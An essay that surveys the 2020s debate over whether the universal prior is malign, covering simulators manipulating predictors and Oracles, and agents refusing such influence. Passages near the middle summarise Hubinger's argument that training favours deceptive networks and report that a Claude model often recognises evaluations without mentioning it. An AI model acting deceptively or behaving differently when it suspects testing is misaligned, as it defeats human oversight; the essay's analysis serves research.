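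In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, the physicist David Wolpert (2024) proves that exact self-simulation is possible in a universe that has computable laws and contains a computer able to run any program. For any future moment, there is a program that makes the computer eventually print the complete state of the universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. The proof relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which lets a program use a copy of its own code.

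The computer always finishes after the moment it describes. If it had finished by then, its memory at that moment would contain a description of the whole universe, including the memory itself and everything outside it, so the description would have to be longer than itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer stores the starting state of its surroundings, counts until the chosen moment has passed, and then works out what the universe was like at that moment.

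This supports nostalgebraist's claim that simulators can't read their own next action from a complete simulation before they act. But Wolpert's proof covers only exact and complete states. A single output bit is much shorter than the computer's memory, so the argument about length doesn't rule out simulators predicting that bit. They could know it by deciding what to send and keeping to the decision.

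### Is rough knowledge enough?

Nostalgebraist allowed that simulators might reason about users without simulating them in full. He thought this could work for finding an output channel, since a channel that users have read once will probably be read again. Choosing what to send seemed much harder, because the simulators would have to forecast the distant future of the users' world. They need a gap between what it takes to use a prior and what it takes to understand it well enough to exploit it, and he had never seen anyone show that this gap exists.

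A commenter replied that such gaps are common. For example, a government might recruit ten experts to advise it. One of them could guess which signs the officials will take as evidence of competence, and use this to gain influence without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. The commenter agreed that a harmful program has to predict more efficiently than the method that contains it. This would be impossible if the containing method were already as efficient as possible, but the methods people build are rarely that efficient.

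Another commenter described a message that requires almost no knowledge of the recipient. If our universe were simple and had a center within reach, we could send a rocket there with a plaque recommending a cartoon. Anyone who simulated our universe and looked at its center would read the recommendation. Simulators who want to change a prediction have a harder task, because they must reproduce the user's data before adding anything of their own.

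The same commenter pointed out that the user's computing power matters. A user might approximate the universal prior by running the first million programs for a million steps each. A program whose world takes longer than that to produce life contributes nothing. The simulators gain weight only if the user can run their entire world, so they have to predict the behavior of someone with more computing power than they have.

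Part of the reply was that theorists usually study an ideal case first and correct for the differences afterward, so they could assume that simulators approximate the prior well and ignore the small remaining error. Nostalgebraist answered that some small effects barely change a system, but others, which physicists call singular, make it behave quite differently however small they are. For example, a fluid with no viscosity slides freely past a wing, but with any viscosity at all, a thin layer of slow-moving fluid forms at the surface. Engineers who ignore this boundary layer get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

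Nostalgebraist suspected that the simulators' situation was singular. If they could compute the universal prior exactly, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside it, and nobody would need to consider deeper levels of simulation. If they can only approximate it, the simulators inside their approximation may have to use a cruder one, and so on down, with each level depending on the one below. The errors might settle down, or they might grow until the result is unrelated to the exact case. He hadn't worked out which.

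The commenter agreed that this was the central issue but thought the error was probably harmless. Chess programs also face a regress, since each player's best move depends on what the other expects, but some play well even though they treat moves deep in the search as random. The commenter also mentioned the reflective oracle, a mathematical device Christiano had worked on. It answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and it answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself.

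A third participant doubted that simulators could send a useful message this way. If they look up what they will send and then send the opposite, the only consistent forecast is an even chance of each. If they send whatever the oracle forecasts, every forecast is consistent, and nothing determines which one comes true. The commenter replied that many cases lie between these extremes. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Both sides wanted a formal model of the situation, but neither had one.

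Nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If everyone lives in a computable world and tries to work out which one it is, would-be simulators could themselves be deceived and might all hold back for that reason. He and another commenter largely agreed that few people might be worth deceiving, though the commenter thought some civilizations might never consider the danger and would obey anyone they believed was simulating them.

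### Worlds with an oracle

Charlie Steiner proposed a way around the loop in 2022. He expected the universal prior to be harmless, because the complicated worlds that could be manipulated far outnumber the simple worlds that could do the manipulating. After estimating the lengths of the programs, he concluded with about 85% confidence that it was not harmless.

In his construction, the simulators look for worlds that are computable except for an oracle, a device that gives the exact answers of the universal prior. They can compute such a world up to the point where somebody first consults the oracle. They note the data this person is about to enter, then write it in their own world, followed by the continuation they want the person to see.

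The simulators may also want to follow the user through later questions. If their program has the most weight, it largely determines the oracle's answers, so they already know the answers. Otherwise, they can prepare for every possible answer, which takes one extra bit for each bit the oracle prints. The number of extra bits grows quickly, but this doesn't put their program at a disadvantage, because other programs can't compute the answers either and need the same extra bits.

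Steiner then compared how many bits the direct program and the simulators each need to pick out the user. The direct program has to pick one computer from all the similar ones in the universe, whereas the simulators consider only those that consult an oracle. Suppose there are 2^70 similar computers and specifying the simulators takes 25 bits, as in an earlier example.

| Computers that consult an oracle | Bits the simulators save | Simulators' lead in bits |
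|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 45 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 30 | 5 |
| 2^70 (all of them) | 0 | −25 |

If only one person in the universe ever consults the oracle, the simulators almost certainly control the answer. If everyone consults it, doing so no longer makes anyone stand out, and Steiner thought its answers would probably be safe. He made an exception for people who stand out in some other way, such as the first person to find an oracle and use it for a decision that affects the rest of the universe. The simulators can save bits by targeting that person, as Christiano's simulators do when they select important predictions.

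Steiner called the result a curiosity, since nobody has an oracle. He didn't expect reasoning abstractly about the simulators to have the same effect on people, because it's very hard to tell what the simulators would want a given string of bits to be. In the comments he allowed that there might be exceptions. For example, if someone built a bomb that would destroy the universe whenever the oracle printed a 1, one might expect most simulators to make the oracle print a 0.

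### The prior of a neural network

Steiner also set aside neural networks of fixed size, because training doesn't favor worlds that the network is too small to simulate. He thought optimizers might still arise inside large networks, because pursuing goals is a useful way to solve problems. He distinguished this from the universal prior, where he thought simulators matter because they have enough computing power to simulate other universes.

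Christiano argued in 2020 that the two cases share a cause. A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but its design and training make some functions easier to reach than others, and this works like a prior. He thought it was the wrong prior because it doesn't match what people believe about the world. As a result, networks need more data than they should and may generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse.

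In his view, a broad prior can represent a belief through a program that describes the world directly, or through a program that reasons about the world using a better prior of its own. Such a reasoner can improve on the outer prior before it sees any data. For example, it can consider only worlds in which it exists and its decisions matter, which rules out the great majority of programs. If the improvement is worth more bits than it takes to specify the reasoner, the reasoner gets more weight than the direct description. This is the same condition as in the example of the 500-bit learner, and it involves no simulated world.

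Christiano expected the simplest good reasoners to have goals, and he had two worries about them. First, a reasoner that is good at questions whose answers people can check may be poor at other questions, which could put AI systems that try to help with hard questions at a disadvantage. Second, the reasoner might want something quite different from accurate predictions. Many goals give a reasoner cause to predict well while someone is checking, and the simplest of these may have nothing to do with what its makers wanted.

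He wasn't sure how serious either problem was in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that they would matter. His preferred remedy was to give the outer system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better. The prior needed only to be good enough that the network, with its limited computing power, could not learn one that predictably outperformed it.

A preference for simple functions may conflict with a preference for fast ones. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later argument by Hubinger, holds that deceptive networks are simpler than ones that really share their developers' aims, so training tends to favor them. They are also slower, because they use computation to decide how to behave. A penalty on computation would therefore count against them, as it does against simulators, but according to the summary developers probably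 could not use one, because the resulting models would perform worse than their competitors. The summary describes these claims as somewhat speculative, and they are based on reasoning about training, not on measurements of which functions networks tend to learn.

Current language models often suspect that a task is a test, but this is a separate question from whether a simplicity prior favors simulators. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in the institute's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Developers do run such tests, in the same physical world as the model's other work,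 and the artificial scenarios often contain clues that give them away. A simulator program that reproduces all of an agent's data leaves no such clues, so the agent's belief about it depends on the prior.

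## Simulations run inside ordinary physics, 2024 to 2026

Steiner's simulators could influence only someone with a device that answers uncomputable questions. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, argued that the danger requires neither such a device nor a world with unusually short laws. His simulators may live in a universe much like ours and run very many simulations on ordinary computers. The universal prior appears only at the end of his argument, as one way to weigh the simulations.

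### The Oracle and the alien crisis

Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent AI that always gives its honest best prediction of what people will observe. He calls it an Oracle, though it is an ordinary program that can compute only what other programs can. Neighboring aliens demand territory, and people must decide whether to give it up or go to war. For each choice, they ask the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the decision ten years later. By any normal calculation the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war should get the higher probability.

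But the Oracle also considers Bostrom's argument. Simulating only the Oracle and its observations takes little computation, so there could be millions of such simulations for every real Oracle that faces such a decision. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one, and that a natural reason to run it would be to influence real Oracles elsewhere. Simulators decide what a simulated Oracle observes after each answer. A real Oracle that thinks it is simulated will therefore predict whatever the simulators would choose to show it, and the people who rely on it will act on that prediction.

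The Oracle next infers that most simulators would probably prefer the aliens to gain, because it judges that human values are unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values are more common. These simulators would show the Oracle a President who disapproves after a war and approves after a concession. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to please the President, and the humans lose their territory.

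A weak opinion about the simulators is enough for this. Suppose the real President would approve of a war with 90% probability and of a concession with 30%. If 60% of simulators favor the aliens, 40% favor the humans, and all of them arrange the President's reaction to match their preference, then the President approves of a war in 40% of simulations and of a concession in 60%. With a million simulations for each real case, the Oracle reports almost exactly 40% and 60%.

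With these numbers, giving in gets the higher probability only if more than three-quarters of the simulations interfere. Matolcsi says he has low confidence that most simulations of an Oracle would exist to influence anyone.

### Asking for the wrong quantity

Matolcsi blames the disaster partly on the difference between the Oracle's position and everyone else's. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens asks why simulators who only wanted to influence an Oracle would simulate a destitute farmer in detail. The Oracle grants that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the Oracle has just heard. The farmer and the Oracle can share all their evidence and still disagree, as in Kosoy's story of the Holy One and the milkmaid.

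He thinks asking for a probability at all was a bigger mistake. Even an Oracle that took the existence of all the humans for granted could conclude that someone was simulating the whole Earth, since this would still take few resources compared with those gained by controlling a universe. But the decision matters far more in reality, where large parts of the universe depend on it, than in a small simulation. Weighting each case by its importance, as Kosoy's critic proposed, corrects for this. If the decision matters a billion times as much in reality, the approval figures return to about 90% for war and 30% for a concession.

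Matolcsi accepts the strange probabilities for himself. He assumes that simulators are especially interested in how young civilizations think about simulations. Suppose such thoughts fill a millionth of all moments in simulations of the whole Earth but a tenth of the moments in simulations of a single person, and that both types contain the same number of moments. Someone thinking about simulations is then 100,000 times as likely to be in a one-person simulation as in a whole-Earth one. On the beach, Matolcsi would put the chance of being alone in a simulation below 50%.

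While writing his post, he thought there was a decent chance that when he finished he would see a message of thanks in the sky, just before the simulators ended the simulation. He still wouldn't have bet a friend $100 on it, because the money would be useless if he won. He bets and acts almost exactly as if he weren't in a simulation, and he advises readers not to change their lives because of the argument.

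### From simulations to bits

It means nothing to say that there are more simulated Oracles than real ones if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many of both. A common remedy is essentially Wei Dai's old rule, which weights universes and the moments within them by description length. Matolcsi finds this intuitive for universes and "very wacky" for moments. A friend who believed in the rule once told him that humanity had benefited its souls by making the hottest object in the known universe, since that made human experiences easier to locate. (A commenter pointed out that particles from space carry at least 100,000 times as much energy as those in the largest accelerator.)

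Matolcsi adopts the rule, and with it the universal prior, for lack of a better answer. The simulators who matter most are then those whose worlds have short descriptions, rather than those with the most computing power. A single simulation in an easily located place can count as much as millions of others. He considers the two arguments otherwise the same, and thinks the universal prior version has distracted people with questions about whether life can arise in tiny Turing machines. If it can't, the simulators can live in universes like ours and run more simulations.

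That last step is weaker than it looks, because under the universal prior a large number of simulations does not automatically make up for the lack of a short description.

### Replies to Matolcsi

Several commenters thought the Oracle was defective because people had wanted predictions about the real world and it gave them predictions that were accurate mainly in simulations. One suggested designing it to aim only for accurate answers for its makers in unsimulated reality. This resembles Matolcsi's remedy, but it requires designers to specify that goal in a form the AI can't reinterpret. Matolcsi replied to another critic that the Oracle makes no elementary error, since most Oracles in its position are in simulations, and that it reports what it expects to observe without seeking any reward.

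Others doubted that an Oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values. Almost any goal gives a civilization a reason to gather computing power, so the existence of simulations is weak evidence of what their owners want. Humans who had won the war might even run simulations of their own to push Oracles the other way. Matolcsi agreed that inferring the simulators' values was speculative, but he expected a superintelligence to infer something about their distribution, and a slight lean is enough. He also argued that complete ignorance wouldn't protect anyone, because all simulators would prefer people to hand power to an AI that serves simulators.

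Another commenter objected that expected values need a prior over worlds just as probabilities do. The commenter thought choosing a prior is partly like choosing one's ethics, though mathematical facts make some choices more natural. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is. Even if there is, simulators can distort an agent's probabilities by creating many copies of it, but an agent that weighs what is at stake is hardly affected by being created in a tiny simulation. Matolcsi considers it a fair deal if the simulators offer the agent something valuable outside the simulation.

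One reply uses Steiner's calculation, in which the simulators' saving shrinks as more computers consult the predictor. If people can copy the predictor and use it without limit, the saving eventually disappears. This reply works only if the extra uses seem worth influencing to the simulators, because they can ignore a trillion copies that answer trivial questions and still target the one that advises on a war.

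Cole Wyeth, who was then working on the theory of the universal prior, didn't believe that any of these considerations applied to people, Oracles or Solomonoff induction. He thought it was very easy to misjudge program lengths by intuition. But he considered Matolcsi's version a correct generalization, and liked that it showed how little the original argument depended on reliable calculation. He later said in the discussion that he had changed his mind.

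### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth had first set out his objections in January 2025, complaining that people kept making claims about the universal prior without proving theorems. He used the name Predictoria for the universe whose inhabitants predict with the prior, and Adversaria for the universe that tries to influence them. Predictoria's inhabitants have reason to care about Adversaria only if it might be producing their observations, that is, if Predictoria might be a simulation. Wyeth thought that unless a simulator helped explain something, adding one to the ordinary laws of physics only made the hypothesis longer. The inhabitants would also have to guess when the simulators would interfere and in which direction.

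Wei Dai answered by comparing program lengths. He assumed, for simplicity, that both universes have the same deterministic laws P and differ only in their starting conditions, which he wrote as ICs. A pointer, Ptr, locates the observer. Writing K(a|b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b, the two totals are

real Predictoria: K(P) + K(ICs_P|P) + K(Ptr_P|…)

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(ICs_A|P) + K(Ptr_Sim|…)

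The laws take the same number of bits in both cases, and Adversaria's civilization adds none, so the comparison depends on the starting conditions and the pointers. Dai expected these to be about equally long in both cases. He supposed that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations at once, and he imagined each as something like a full-scale physical reconstruction of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots to influence crucial events.

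How much the trillion adds depends on how the pointer finds one of them. Two simple cases use the invented lengths given earlier for the direct program.

| | Real Predictoria | Reconstructions scattered through space | Simulations in a numbered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to one copy | 400 | 400 | 440 |
| Total for one copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
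| Number of copies | 1 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Combined weight | 2^−1,000 | about 2^−960 | about 2^−1,000 |

Reconstructions with their own coordinates are favored by 40 bits, but numbered simulations leave the odds even, for the same reason that running a mind on many numbered computers adds no weight to it. Dai's choice of example is important because full-scale reconstructions fit the first case better, while simulations on computers, which take up much less room, fit the second.

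Dai's argument also required civilizations like Adversaria to have a combined weight not much below that of civilizations like Predictoria. If only one civilization in a thousand develops this technology and wants to use it this way, the simulations lose 10 bits. They still lead by 30 bits in the scattered case but trail by 10 bits in the other.

Dai compared the combined weights of the two classes of civilizations because any single Adversaria might not choose to simulate this particular Predictoria. If an Adversaria spreads its trillion runs over a trillion different histories, it simulates each of them only once. But universes with other starting conditions contain other simulators. If they all pick histories about as often as those histories really occur, together they still make a trillion copies of each one.

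### The moment of interference

Wyeth had argued in January that a departure from ordinary physics looks less and less likely the longer none occurs. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives an event that hasn't happened in n days a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening the next day, or about 0.1% after 1,000 days. Dai thought simulators could avoid this decline. After interfering in one simulation, they could stop it and use the computers to run another from a record of the untouched history. There would then always be plenty of simulations that matched everything Predictoria had seen.

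In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Wyeth replied that a complete description of a simulated Predictoria must also specify when the interference happens. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k moments can have descriptions that short. For example, at most 1,023 days can have a description shorter than ten bits. These could include all of the first 1,000 days, but at most about a thousandth of the first million. Easily described moments must therefore become rare over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this type. The argument also applies to Dai's recycled simulations, because each needs its own description and their total weight is limited.

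"Eventually" may be a very long time. Specifying an ordinary day by its number takes about 10 bits for day 1,000, 20 for day one million and 30 for day one billion. Simulators with a 40-bit lead would keep part of that lead until roughly day 2^40, about three billion years later. A late day may also have a short description, such as the first day anyone builds some important machine. Wyeth accepted that fear of Adversaria might influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

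### A predictor that doesn't expect to exist

Wyeth originally trusted the universal prior to weigh evidence properly. He reasoned that if it gave significant weight to simulators, people should too, and the result could not be called an attack. Conversations at a Carnegie Mellon University conference partly changed his mind. He gave particular credit to Sam Eisenstat, whose explanation of the argument finally persuaded him.

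He was persuaded because the universal prior does not assume that it is "running on a computer". People know that any predictor of our universe is part of it, but the prior gives no extra weight to streams that reach a predictor. Simulators favor such streams, so part of what they save through selection comes from correcting the prior's mistake. Kosoy's physicalist agents were meant to avoid that mistake.

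The same separation from the world causes problems for AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and prove that they occur. They focus on a variant that uses a universal prior to jointly predict its own actions and observations.

When Adversaria has its own laws, Wyeth thought the outcome depended on whether those laws take more bits to specify than a direct pointer to the predictor's planet. He also thought Adversaria's advantage was limited. Its inhabitants fill their universe, so defining intelligence should take few extra bits once its laws are specified, and a direct program could use that definition to find the planet. If the laws take 300 bits and extracting the definition takes 20, a direct program needs at most 320 bits for this step, so Adversaria's advantage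 is at most 20 bits. The extraction is the weak point, because a definition that picks out intelligence under one set of laws may not do so under another. Finding the planet also isn't the same as finding an important decision.

### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth no longer saw an obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he thought Adversaria had to meet demanding conditions. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve under them. If a short program could specify intelligence directly, that program could point straight to the predictor, and Adversaria would be unnecessary. Life must also evolve fairly soon, because specifying a very late moment may take many bits. The AI researcher Abram Demski had noticed this timing problem, and Wyeth thought the simple solutions to it ran into the other obstacles.

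Adversaria's inhabitants must then care a lot about influencing other mathematical worlds, which Wyeth suspected was a philosophical mistake. They also need much computing power and may have to coordinate with other simulators, whom they can't model exactly because no computable world contains the universal prior. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria well enough to be influenced.

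Dai's assumption of shared laws removes some of these difficulties. Our own existence would show that the laws can produce intelligent life, and the simulators wouldn't have to arise unusually late. Even if they waited until their universe was a thousand times as old as ours is now, specifying the time would take only about ten more bits. One of Wyeth's commenters asked whether the simulators might live in Predictoria's own future, where they could reuse records of the data. The starting conditions would then be identical, leaving only the pointers to compare. The remaining obstacles are the simulators' motives, their ability to coordinate and Predictoria's ability to guess what they want.

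Wyeth compared this reasoning to an argument for intelligent design made to someone who believes that minds are separate from matter. According to that argument, it is surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself. The listener would then have reason to work out what this being wants and do it, in case it overturns the natural order as a punishment. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to reject such reasoning as needlessly complicated. He now thought it would give the reasoning more weight than people might, because it would assign a low probability to running inside a robot.

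He still guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Adversaria doesn't start far ahead of the alternatives and loses weight as time passes. Any robot built in our universe would also have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to that.

### Can an agent refuse?

One of Wyeth's commenters suspected that the problem was more with how agents make decisions than with the prior. Simulators try to influence an agent's prior only if they expect the agent to give in. They have no reason to simulate an agent that would never give in, so such an agent can safely believe that they don't. If a reputation for refusing leaves only one civilization in 2^50 willing to try, the simulators lose 50 bits, more than the 40 they gained from a trillion scattered copies.

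An opponent answered that an agent can't choose anything without a model of its situation, and that this model comes from the prior. To the agent, malign hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs about the world. On an ordinary day, its model may suddenly predict that most of its options lead to catastrophe. The agent can't dismiss this prediction as the product of a malign hypothesis, because that suspicion would be another belief drawn from the same prior.

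The defender tried to make the proposal precise. Let q be the real world and q_M the world in which an agent M simulates everything that agent A observes. M is malign if q_M is more probable than q, given A's observations. But M runs the simulation only if it expects to influence A, so q_M has zero probability if we suppose that A's choices ignore the simulation. The opponent couldn't see what this supposition meant for an agent that has to trust its own model. The defender admitted that nobody had yet formalized the decision theory this requires.

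The proposal seems most plausible as a policy that designers build in before the agent forms any beliefs about simulators, because once the agent expects disaster from disobedience, refusing looks like a terrible mistake. Refusal also deters only simulators who can predict it. A commenter on Steiner's argument had suggested a similar policy of assuming that one isn't simulated and never checking. If simulators foresaw this, they might not bother to run the simulation, and the assumption would then be true.

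Wyeth and another commenter discussed a different defense, which was to make the agent a causal decision theorist, choosing actions only for what they cause. Wyeth thought such an agent would serve only the universe it believed it was in. If that belief was mistaken, he thought experience would correct it. The commenter replied that simulators could still run so many copies of the agent that it would believe it was in one of their simulations, and then reward it for obeying. Wyeth answered that a trillion copies don't make being simulated a trillion times more probable, and that the agent learns something as soon as a promised reward fails to appear. He conceded that threats could stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out what happens if it disobeys.

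The commenter's strongest point was that the simulators might ask for something irreversible, such as building an AI that shares their goals and giving it power, so a missing reward would be noticed too late. The commenter thought any fixed prior that misjudged the weight of some worlds by a few factors of ten would be vulnerable to this. But the commenter didn't expect it to happen to real AI systems, which would start with something like human common sense and adopt a formal method only after understanding such traps.

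### Simulated minds and the length of a pointer

Dai's comparison assumes that a pointer can locate a simulated observer as easily as a real one. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a November 2025 post, gives a reason to doubt this for observers in computers. It reconstructs an argument about consciousness by the writer cube_flipper. Predicting experiences requires a theory of physics, a bridge rule specifying what it is like to be a given region of space and time, and a pointer to the right region. A bridge rule that reads experiences directly from a physical quantity, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain, could be fairly short. If experience depends on computation, the rule may also have to decode electronic parts into logic gates, gates into machine code, and machine code into the program that runs the mind.

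The post is about which theory of consciousness to prefer, but this point also matters for simulations. If there are five layers and each takes 50 bits to decode, a simulated mind needs 250 more bits than a biological one, and a trillion copies could offset only 40 of them. A full-scale physical reconstruction wouldn't need the extra bits. Neither would a simulation that only has to imitate a data stream, because the simulators can write the data in whatever place and format are easiest to read.

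The penalty would also shrink if there were a short general rule for deciding which computations a physical object carries out. The post's author has a strong intuition that one exists, but calls the problem unsolved. A commenter imagined someone who keeps moving from one physical medium to another while the computation stays the same. A rule based on physics might then need a new clause for every medium.

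The physicist Markus Müller starts from an observer's present state of information, without pointers to physical copies, and considers the probabilities of the states that could come next. In the theory presented in *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), the number of physical or simulated copies of an observer doesn't by itself determine those probabilities. The theory therefore implies that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' experience from their own point of view.

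Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) discusses a patient who asks whether he will wake up in a computer simulation. It offers only the rule of thumb that the simulation should be algorithmically simple. The patient probably won't wake up in a complicated paradise tailored to his wishes. By the same rule, Dai's trillion copies would not matter in themselves, and a complicated interference would be an unlikely next experience.

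### Would anyone want to influence other worlds?

In a separate exchange, Wyeth and Dai discussed the assumption behind Adversaria's motive, that other mathematical worlds are real enough to be worth influencing. Wyeth gave about a 33% chance to the hypothesis that our universe belongs to an enormous collection, such as the output of one short program that runs every other program. He gave nearly all of the remaining 67% to a rival claim, that taking this hypothesis seriously is a philosophical mistake that a superintelligence would recognize.

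Dai asked how even a superintelligence could rule such worlds out. They are consistent and have short descriptions, and no observation seems able to count against them. Wyeth found this circular, because a program that runs all programs is short only if one has already decided to measure things by programs. The universal prior's success at prediction didn't persuade him that reality is made of programs. He also pointed out, as Hutter had, that predicting anything from such a collection requires bits to locate our universe in it.

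They also disagreed about the evidence from physics. Dai saw nothing in our universe that looked uncomputable. Wyeth replied that a source of bits with an uncomputable pattern might look to us exactly like coin flips. By the end, Wyeth said the discussion had moved his intuitions slightly toward Dai's.

If Wyeth is right about the mistake, advanced civilizations will learn to avoid it, and few will devote resources to influencing worlds they don't believe in. This would weaken Christiano's argument more than Matolcsi's, because a single large enough universe could contain both the simulators and distant Oracles for them to influence.

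Matolcsi returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the first post in a sequence that tries to use one framework for priors, infinite ethics and the question of who one is. He argues that defining probability by a formal prior isn't very useful and doesn't match how people normally think about probability. One of his reasons is that the universal prior gives unintuitive results about simulations that contain only one person.

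A commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* answered that an unintuitive result isn't evidence against the prior, because the ordinary idea of probability may be wrong. If one-person simulations seem plausible and nothing else explains why, the commenter would feel rationally forced to take them into account, and would trust the universal prior more because it predicted them.
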